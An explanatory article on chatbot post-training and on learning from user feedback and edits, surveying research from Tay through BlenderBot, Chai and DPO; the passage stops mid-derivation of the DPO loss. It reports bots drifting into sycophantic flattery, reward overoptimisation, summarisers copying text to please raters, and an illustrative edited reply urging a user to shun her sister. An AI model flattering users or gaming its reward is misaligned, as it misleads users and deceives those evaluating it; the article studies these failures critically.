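# Training chatbots on human preferences and user edits: how offline tuning works and what it risks

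## How a language model becomes a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most widely used chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and their makers build them in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. During post-training, engineers adjust the same network so that it answers people instead of continuing their sentences. Human judgement enters mostly at this later stage. Paid annotators write sample answers or pick the better of two replies. Users rate replies, abandon chats and, in some products, rewrite what the bot said. Any of this can become training data for the next version.

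### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers written together as $\theta$, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual next token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says that training sets usually contain 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which laboratories obtain by filtering a collection ten to twenty times larger.

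This stage produces a base model, which is poor at conversation. Asked for the capital of France, it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are a common kind of text. This example comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), which also shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from 2024, continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but it had not learned to stop after answering and went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar.

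Base models have another property that matters for chatbots: they can continue many kinds of speaker. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the distribution of human utterances as a mixture:

$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

In this formula, $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is everything unstated about the speaker, such as mood, beliefs and aims. One can read the formula as drawing a speaker who would fit the conversation, then drawing something that speaker would say. A longer or more distinctive conversation narrows the range of possible speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why a text predictor might learn to infer the writer. Values and style persist across what one person writes, so inferring them makes the rest of the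 text easier to predict.

The evidence that tuning narrows a model's mixture of voices to one is decent but indirect. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models gave human turns roughly the same probability as their own output, while the tuned versions gave their own output very high probability and human text much lower probability. One would expect this result if tuning does narrow the mixture, but the test measures only probabilities and doesn't identify a speaker inside the network. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports directions in the internal activity of OLMo-3, an open model, that correspond to character traits and were already present after 0.22% of pretraining. Most of these directions could still steer the tuned version.

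*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training as teaching the base model to play one particular character, the helpful AI assistant. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, summarised in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the model can still play other characters but is less likely to. If that is right, a company that tunes a chatbot on its users' favourite replies may only be making an existing character more likely, rather than teaching the model a new one.

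### Copying good replies

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example replies. Developers first need a format for conversations. The software joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the bot's earlier replies into a single string, with markers to show who is speaking, and ends the string with a marker that opens the bot's turn. Even a finished chatbot produces its reply by continuing this string.

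The loss is the one from pretraining, restricted to the reply:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ is the example reply, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in a given context. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logs of the reply's token probabilities. Trainers leave the user's words out of this sum, so the model is not trained to predict them. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its loss is 4.6. If training raises them to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.6. In long conversations, some trainers count only the bot's last turn and others count all of its turns.

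OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples for SFT. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. According to Lambert, even a few thousand examples can change a model's manner a good deal. SFT raises the probability of the reply in each example, but it doesn't show the model which other replies would have been worse.

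### Scoring replies by comparison

Comparisons fill that gap. An annotator sees two replies to the same context and marks one as better, which makes a preference pair. A large part of the method's appeal is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the mark is only relative, so the chosen reply may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

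To turn such marks into a score for any reply, engineers train a reward model, typically a language model with its output layer changed to produce a single number $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of all kinds:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

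If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. This loss is 0.31 for a pair if the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

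The formula assumes that people's choices all come from a single scale plus noise. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent those preferences. The reward model also has no information about who made each choice or why, so it averages over whoever happened to be in the data.

With a reward model in hand, the engineers return to the policy. They let it write replies to a batch of prompts, score the replies, and shift the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and score. Left alone, it would chase the score wherever it led, including into text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. The standard objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which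 is the model as it stood before this round of tuning:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The prompts come from a collection $D$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over replies the new policy writes, and the penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence. Suppose only two replies are possible, the reference model gives each 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. A policy that gives the better reply 90% raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, with a divergence of 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.04, well below the 0.4 gain in reward. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so keeping the reply at 50% gives a higher objective than raising it to 90%.

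The penalty discourages divergence from the reference model but does not forbid any reply. If the reference model gives some reply one time in a million, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of 13.8, and a large enough reward can still outweigh the resulting penalty. Some later methods, including direct preference optimisation, train the policy for the same objective on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model.

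### Offline rounds in a loop

These methods differ in where the replies come from. In online training, the current model writes new replies during training and something scores them. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed set of replies collected earlier. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline case as learning the best policy possible from a static dataset, with no interaction with the environment until training ends. SFT on stored replies is offline. The InstructGPT recipe is a hybrid because its last step uses a reward model to score new replies, but that reward model was trained on human judgements collected earlier.

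Offline training is cheaper and easier to control, and with live customers it may be the only acceptable option. But an improved policy must by definition do something that isn't in the records, so the records offer little help in predicting how that will go. Levine and colleagues illustrate this problem with a result about imitation. If a learner errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the situations in its data, the best guarantee on its mistakes over $H$ steps grows with $H^2\epsilon$ when it trains only on recorded situations, and with $H\epsilon$ when it can also train on situations that its own actions led to. At a 1% error rate and ten steps, that is 1 against 0.1, ignoring a constant. The first bound is higher because one mistake can lead the learner into situations missing from its data, where the 1% error rate no longer holds. The same can happen in a conversation, because every reply becomes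 context for the next.

A company with a live product can reduce the problem by training in rounds. It deploys a model, logs the conversations and users' reactions, freezes the log, trains a new version on it, and deploys that version to produce the next log. Each round is offline, since no user judges a reply from the new version until it ships, but each new log contains replies from the version just deployed. Earlier researchers called this arrangement "growing batch" learning. It is useful because preference data works best when the replies come from a model closely related to the one being trained, as they do in a product's own log.

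Little is publicly known about how companies run such loops. The report on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, described 14 batches of preference data and five successive versions tuned on human feedback, but that feedback came from paid annotators, not users. According to Lambert, leading models as of 2026 go through many rounds, and their makers do not publish the full details. He also notes that companies train on users' choices in some products and only use them to compare versions in others.

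### What users leave in the log

Users give some feedback deliberately, by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two replies shown side by side. The side-by-side choice directly yields a preference pair. Much more feedback is implicit. Trainers treat behaviour such as regenerating a reply, continuing the chat, closing the tab or sending an angry message as a judgement. These signals are hard to interpret. A user may regenerate a reply out of annoyance or curiosity, and may continue a chat because they are enjoying it or because the bot still has not answered their question.

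An edit carries more information than any of these, because the user shows what the reply should have been. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) record each edit as a context $x$, the bot's reply $y$ and the user's version $y'$, with $y' = y$ when the user changes nothing. They define the edit cost as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns $y$ into $y'$. They argue that people edit because they need the result, so the edits are free and should be of reasonable quality, whereas annotators are paid to do an artificial task and their work needs checking. This argument is strongest for the writing and coding assistants they have in mind, where an email must work on its recipient and a program must run. In chats with a companion bot, which is offered as a friend, partner or character, edits face no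 such outside test.

Editing a reply can have two separate effects. The first is immediate and limited to the current conversation. If the product replaces the original reply $y$ with the edited text $y'$, the model generates its next reply as if the bot had written $y'$. That reply comes from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y', u)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, u)$, where $u$ is the user's next message. The weights $\theta$ don't change. On the mixture view, the edited text is also evidence about what kind of speaker the bot is, so later replies may well keep to that voice. The effect doesn't carry over to other users or to new chats that lack the edited text.

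A user's edit can also change the model's weights, but only if the company keeps the log, trains on it and releases the result. The change can then show up in chats that contain no edits. How far it spreads depends partly on whose data is used. Misra and colleagues allow for training on one person's edits, to fit that person, and for pooling many people's edits to learn general preferences. With pooled data, one user's edit can change the responses other users get.

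### One edited reply

Suppose a user tells a companion bot that they have quarrelled with their sister and want to stay in. The bot replies, "That sounds hard. Would you like to call her tomorrow?" The user edits this to "Stay with me tonight. You don't need her." For the rest of that chat, the model continues from the edited version. The log holds the context, the original reply and the edited reply, and a trainer could use them in several ways.

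The trainer could treat the edited reply as an example for the model to copy. SFT on this record would make the model more likely to write those two sentences, or similar ones, after a message about a family quarrel.

The same record also makes a preference pair, with the user's version as the winner. If a reward model had scored the two replies equally, training on this pair would move their scores apart. At a gap of 2, the model would predict that people choose "Stay with me tonight" over the suggested phone call 88% of the time. The pair records only that the edited reply beat the original, not whether the edited reply is good.

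The trainer could instead keep only the edit cost. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the edit cost here is eight, from six word substitutions and two word deletions in a ten-word reply. That number indicates that the suggestion to call the sister was a poor reply, but not what replaced it. A rewrite urging the user to call her at once might have had the same edit cost.

The log doesn't include the user's reasons, so we can't tell what they wanted. Perhaps they wanted comfort before advice and would have accepted any warm sentence. They may have been writing a scene with a possessive character, in which case the line is good fiction. They may have wanted the bot to speak against the sister only that evening, or they may have a lasting preference for a companion that does. Each possibility implies a different set of future conversations in which the bot should talk this way. Whoever assembles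 the training data has to choose among these possibilities or train on the record without choosing.

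## 2019 to 2023: the first chatbots tuned on their users' reactions

Researchers turned to offline training because they wanted a chatbot to learn from the public without letting users change it as they talked to it. Microsoft had seen the danger in March 2016, when it released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot that based its replies on its exchanges with users. Some users sent it abusive messages, Tay began to post inflammatory tweets, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

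Offline training puts a delay between what users type and what the bot learns from it. During the delay, developers can delete abuse from the log, train a new version and test it before release. If they leave the log full of abuse, the model will still learn it despite the delay.

### Rewards read from chats

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) described an early attempt to tune an open-ended chatbot offline on real conversations. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work with more data and more carefully chosen rewards. The researchers, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained over 40 small dialogue models on film scripts and Reddit threads and put them on a website for people to chat with.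 They collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply for the first study and 46,061 for the second. With Tay in mind, they removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid input, which made up about 2% of the larger log.

Users of the website could vote each reply up or down. They were told to vote but did so too rarely to give a good training signal, so the researchers computed rewards from the text of the chats instead. In 2019 they rewarded positive sentiment in the user's messages, laughter, long conversations, long user messages, similarity in meaning between the user's and the bot's messages, and questions from the bot. In 2020 they computed 30 such measures and kept those that differed between upvoted and downvoted replies. Conversation length failed this check because upvoted replies did not score higher on it.

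The final reward combined eight measures. Two scored the user's next message for sentiment, using a network that predicts which emojis go with a tweet, and for laughter, by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol". Two compared the user's message with the bot's reply, one by shared words and one by similarity of meaning. The other four depended only on the bot's text and rewarded positive sentiment, asking questions, and avoiding repetition within a reply and across the conversation. Each measure had a weight of 0.10 or 0.15. The researchers tried three sets of weights and picked one by chatting with the resulting bots, so the reward also reflected their own preferences.

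### Why untried replies look too good

The group started from Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward will follow each possible next step. In a chat, the state $s_t$ is the conversation so far, and the action $a_t$ is the bot's next token, out of a vocabulary of 20,000. Training moves each estimate $Q$ towards a target:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

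Here $r_t$ is the reward at this step, and $\gamma$, set to 0.5 in the 2020 experiments, shrinks later rewards. Taking the maximum means assuming that the bot will then choose the token with the highest estimate.

When the estimates are noisy, that maximum tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased, because taking the highest one selects for upward errors. Suppose two tokens are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.5 instead of 0. With ten such tokens, the average of the highest estimate is 0.998.

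Estimates are noisiest where the log has poor coverage, meaning that it contains few or none of the replies that the tuned model might give. In online training, the overestimate can be useful because the bot tries the overrated reply, people react badly, and the estimate falls. Offline training has no new reactions to correct the estimate. The error also spreads, since the target for each token contains the estimate for the next. The group's plain Q-learning bot produced text that scored well by its own estimates but that no person would write. It asked a question at every turn, always used the maximum of 30 tokens, and used phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

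The main remedy was a KL penalty. For each token, the researchers replaced the plain reward with

$$\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $p$ is the reference model, in this case the dialogue model before reinforcement learning, $\pi$ is the policy, and $c$ is a constant that they set to 2. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises that to 0.5, the two logarithms together come to −6.2. A reward of 12.4 on that token would only just cancel this. The penalty works because the reference model has seen far more language than the log contains, so it carries information about which sentences are plausible even where no user ever reacted to them.

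The second remedy was to make the estimates pessimistic. The researchers ran the network that supplies the future estimate five times, each time with a different random part of it switched off (a technique called dropout), and kept the lowest result. For example, a familiar reply might get estimates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, while an unfamiliar one gets 3.0, −0.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The unfamiliar reply has the higher average (1.4 against 1.0), but the familiar reply ranks first under this method because its lowest estimate is higher (0.9 against −0.5).

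### The test with 80 users

For the 2020 test, the researchers recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person talked with seven or eight bots for at least six turns and rated every bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total can range from 5 to 35. The last column below shows how positively users reacted in their messages, in standard deviations from the average.

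| Bot | Total rating (95% interval) | Positive reactions from users |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned dialogue model | 16.03 ± 1.93 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.10 |
| The same with a softened maximum | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, an earlier offline method | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with the lowest of five estimates | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.12 |
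| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 0.01 |

Among the tuned bots, those with the KL penalty did best, and their lead over the other offline methods was highly significant in the group's statistical test. Pessimism alone added little, since the gap between 8.70 and 9.38 is within the margin of error. But people gave their highest ratings to the bot that had not gone through reinforcement learning, even though the KL-penalised bots drew warmer reactions.

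Jaques and colleagues blamed repetition. The biggest gap was in diversity, where the untuned model scored 4.05 and the better KL-penalised bot scored 2.65. They suspected that, with so little data, the bots had narrowed their talk to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. Their tests of single rewards fit this explanation. A bot tuned only to avoid repetition scored 15.48 in total, close to the untuned model. All eight bots tuned on a single reward scored above 11.30, the softened-maximum method's total with all eight rewards together. With about 40 ratings per bot, some of these differences may be noise.

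The rewards also changed how the bots talked. In the 2019 study, every model tuned on users' reactions used more cheerful and supportive language, and the 2020 paper reports that bots tuned to make users laugh became extremely supportive. The researchers measured this change by counting stock phrases such as "you're right", "you are not alone" and "you are beautiful". The bots gave compliments no one had asked for because compliments easily drew a pleasant reaction. Later researchers studied a more serious form of this behavior as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

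### Fresh labels or batches

The MIT group learned from a log that other models had produced. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), tested how much it matters whether annotators judge the current model's own text. The researchers tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, using a reward model trained on annotators' choices among four candidate texts. In the offline version, annotators judged only text from the original model. In the online version, they kept judging new text as training went on, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

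On simple matters of style, the offline and online models performed about equally well. With 5,000 labels each, annotators chose the offline model's text 50% of the time when the aim was a happy continuation of a story and 48% when it was a vivid one. But with 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 64% according to its table of results. For news articles the figure was 65%. The researchers expected some such gap, because a policy that has moved far from the original model produces text unlike that in the reward model's data, which is another coverage problem. The size of the gap is uncertain, since separate training runs varied a good deal and repeating them with human annotators was expensive.

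The software for collecting labels online was complicated, a fault in one part stopped everything, and by the time quality checks identified a careless annotator, some of that person's labels had already been used to train the reward model. These problems may be why the researchers were slow to notice that their best-rated summarisers mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Annotators preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some annotators were checking for copying because that was quick to do.

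A bug gave the researchers another reason to slow down. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model still wrote fluent text while training pushed it towards the lowest ratings. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. They concluded that the best compromise was to train in rounds and collect a new batch of judgements on the current model before each round.

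In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sent annotators large batches of summary pairs instead of collecting labels continuously, and retrained on everything collected so far. They kept in close touch with the annotators through a shared chat room and regular feedback. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). A tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The improvement over earlier work can't be credited to batches alone, because the team had also changed the models and the training of annotators. But the results did show that labelling in batches need not lower quality.

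The same study contains an early, clear case of reward overoptimisation, in which the reward score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The researchers trained a range of policies against one frozen reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. People liked the summaries better at first, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Training in batches limits this problem only if each round stops early enough for new human judgements to correct the reward model.

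Stiennon and colleagues also tested something close to user edits. They had annotators improve summaries with minimal changes, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people, because it had learned to favour longer summaries.

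Using preference data in batches became normal practice. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that its reward models improved as more preference data came in, which let Meta train progressively better chat versions.

### Helpers and trolls

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States. It thereby took on the problem of relying on the public, who can't be trained or dismissed as annotators can. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) uses the term "continual learning", but a footnote explains that Meta would train the model in successive large batches and would not update it during conversations.

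In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed roughly the first three months of this log, which held over 227,000 conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this rough rule, about 60,000 were adversarial. Outside judges rated 75% of people's messages as good in the standard conversations and only 45% in the adversarial ones. If Meta had simply trained the bot to imitate its users, the bot would have learned from both groups.

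The users' votes only partly matched the judges' ratings. Judges rated as good 89.7% of the bot's messages that users had liked, 82.5% of those that users had not voted on, and 45.8% of those that users had marked as inappropriate. Some users who flagged messages that the judges found good were presumably careless or mischievous, but others may have had reasons that a paid judge could not see from the transcript.

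To separate helpful users from trolls, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked at each person's whole record. They worked on a simpler task than tuning a chatbot, namely training a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some users label them falsely. Their most successful method goes as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, and for each part train a classifier on all the others.
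2. Use that classifier to predict the labels in the part left out.
3. Discard everything from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
4. From the remaining users, discard the individual messages whose labels disagree.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

In the main experiment, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Training on all the messages led to an error rate of 31%. Judging each message on its own and discarding the suspicious ones lowered the rate to 19%, and the method above lowered it to 12%. A perfect filter would have reached 8%. A user's record helps because one odd label may be an honest mistake, but eight out of ten are probably deliberate.

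The method failed against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and mark every one as safe. Against these trolls, filtering raised the error rate to 28%, from 21% without filtering. This failure matters because, when chat logs come without safety labels from users, a trainer who treats every message as acceptable is in effect accepting the gaslight troll's labels. Ju and colleagues did find that assessing each user's behaviour as a whole also improved troll detection on a small sample of real BlenderBot 3 conversations.

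For the successor, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues built a reward model from users' votes and crowdworkers' judgements. They then trained the bot to give good replies and, using Cringe loss, to avoid bad ones. This loss compares each token of a bad reply with another token that the model considers likely at the same point, and makes the bad one less probable. Adversarial chats were useful for teaching the bot what to avoid, because the old bot had said something inappropriate in 2.4% of its messages in those chats, four times as often as in ordinary ones. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new bot's replies as good, up from 85.3%. Because the training also relied on crowdworkers, this result supports using users' reactions with paid checking, not users' reactions alone.

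### Chai: keeping people in the app

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research used its users' behaviour, rather than paid judges, to train bots to keep people chatting. The company's app had millions of daily users, who talked to bots that acted as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers started with a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They found that ordinary dialogue data made the bots bland.

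They trained the reward model on what they call pseudo-labels, which are labels of good or bad that a program derives from users' behaviour. One pseudo-label marked a reply as bad if it was among the last before the user left, and as good otherwise. Another marked a reply as bad if the user regenerated it. They also tried star ratings, but 84% gave the full four stars, which left little to learn from. The log contained 50 million partial conversations.

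For each turn, GPT-J wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, so it can only choose from what the chatbot already tends to write. If one reply in ten would be flirtatious without selection, at least one of four candidates is flirtatious 34% of the time, so selection can't raise the share above 34%. A kind of reply that the model writes once in a thousand turns can reach 0.4% at most. Switching off the reward model would immediately restore the old behaviour, whereas a change to the weights stays until someone retrains the model. The selected replies do remain in the conversation and the log, and Irvine and colleagues hoped to train later versions of the chatbot and the reward model on such logs.

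The company evaluated its reward models with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product over the same period. The most informative test followed groups of new users for thirty days and measured conversation length and retention, meaning the share of users who still used the app on a given day after their first chat. All figures are changes relative to a group whose bot had no reward model.

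| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Users were assigned at random and each retention figure has a margin of 4.5 points, so the 30% gain is solid evidence that selection kept more people in the app. The gain is relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have remained after a month, about 13 would now remain. The table also undermines the researchers' initial assumption that people who are enjoying a bot both talk longer and come back more. The label that lengthened chats most improved retention least. Perhaps people are more likely to come back the next week after replies they don't want to replace than after replies that invite one more message.

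More training data helped more than a bigger reward model. Ten times as many examples added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5.0. This gives companies a reason to log everything, since an app with many users gets such examples free.

### What different signals bring out

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined what the favoured replies were like, which retention figures don't show. They took 3.1 million bot messages from the public BlenderBot log of August 2022 to January 2023 and, for each of several implicit signals, trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get the desired reaction. A smaller BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters then generated 20 candidate replies per turn, and the classifier picked one. As at Chai, this left the chatbot's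 weights unchanged.

Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with those of the original bot. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage that it lost. The other columns give the percentage of replies that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, labeled as having each trait. Its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| Signal used for selection | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
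|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0 | 9.0 | 32.5 |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| User's next message has 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Next message is not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| Next message is positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 41.0 |
| Next message is joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 49.0 |

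Only the leads of 12.0 and 9.5 are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Selecting for long answers or for joyful ones produced replies that people preferred, but selecting for long answers also made the bot unfriendly more often. Selecting for any answer at all brought no improvement and made controversial replies more common. The classifier used for this registers only whether a message arrived, so it treats angry and delighted messages alike. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may provoke people into answering again.

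The signals based on sentiment look safest here, but the researchers caution that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a bad day or an injustice the user wants to be indignant about. This matters more for a companion bot than for most chatbots, and it can't show up in a table of average traits. Selecting for joy also did not reduce the share of insincere replies, which was 22.5%, compared with 20% for the original bot.

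### Engagement as a sign of quality

By 2023, researchers disagreed about what they could learn about a chatbot from engagement, meaning how often, how long or how much people use a product. Irvine and colleagues argued that because a social chatbot exists to entertain, chat length and whether users return directly measure whether it succeeds. They considered paid raters slow and subjective by comparison. Their argument has some merit, since people who come back after thirty days do so by choice and without being paid.

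Other researchers saw engagement as a rough stand-in for quality that could mislead. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues found that the bot that got users to type the most did not get the best ratings, and they called such rewards "not a perfect proxy" for human judgement. Pang and colleagues cited the work on Chai and responded that engagement measures had bad side effects, which other signals could reduce. Chai's own tests also give a reason for caution about conversation length, because when the company delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter even though the replies were no worse.

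Neither side measured how the chats affected users. Stiennon and colleagues had warned in 2020 that human feedback could be used to train models that manipulate people or make them dependent on the technology. An A/B test on retention doesn't show whether users return on day 30 because they enjoy the chats or because they depend on them.

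## 2022 to 2024: preference tuning from a fixed dataset

While Meta and Chai were learning from the public, OpenAI relied on paid annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example replies, which the researchers used for SFT on roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative replies to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers ran reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 customer prompts, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

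Annotators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues note that these preferences were mostly those of the contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. The sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard for a few years.

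The third step is awkward because the policy has to write new text throughout training, and PPO usually needs three other networks in memory: the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed algebraically that most of this is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on recorded preference pairs with a loss about as simple as that of SFT.

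### Deriving the DPO loss

Take a single context $x$ and suppose for now that the reward $r$ is known. With the KL penalty written out, the standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) \Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation with the same solution:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) \right]$$

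Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever makes the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The logarithm of $\pi^*$ is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta - \log Z$. Substituting this into the minimisation leaves

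$$\min_\pi \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

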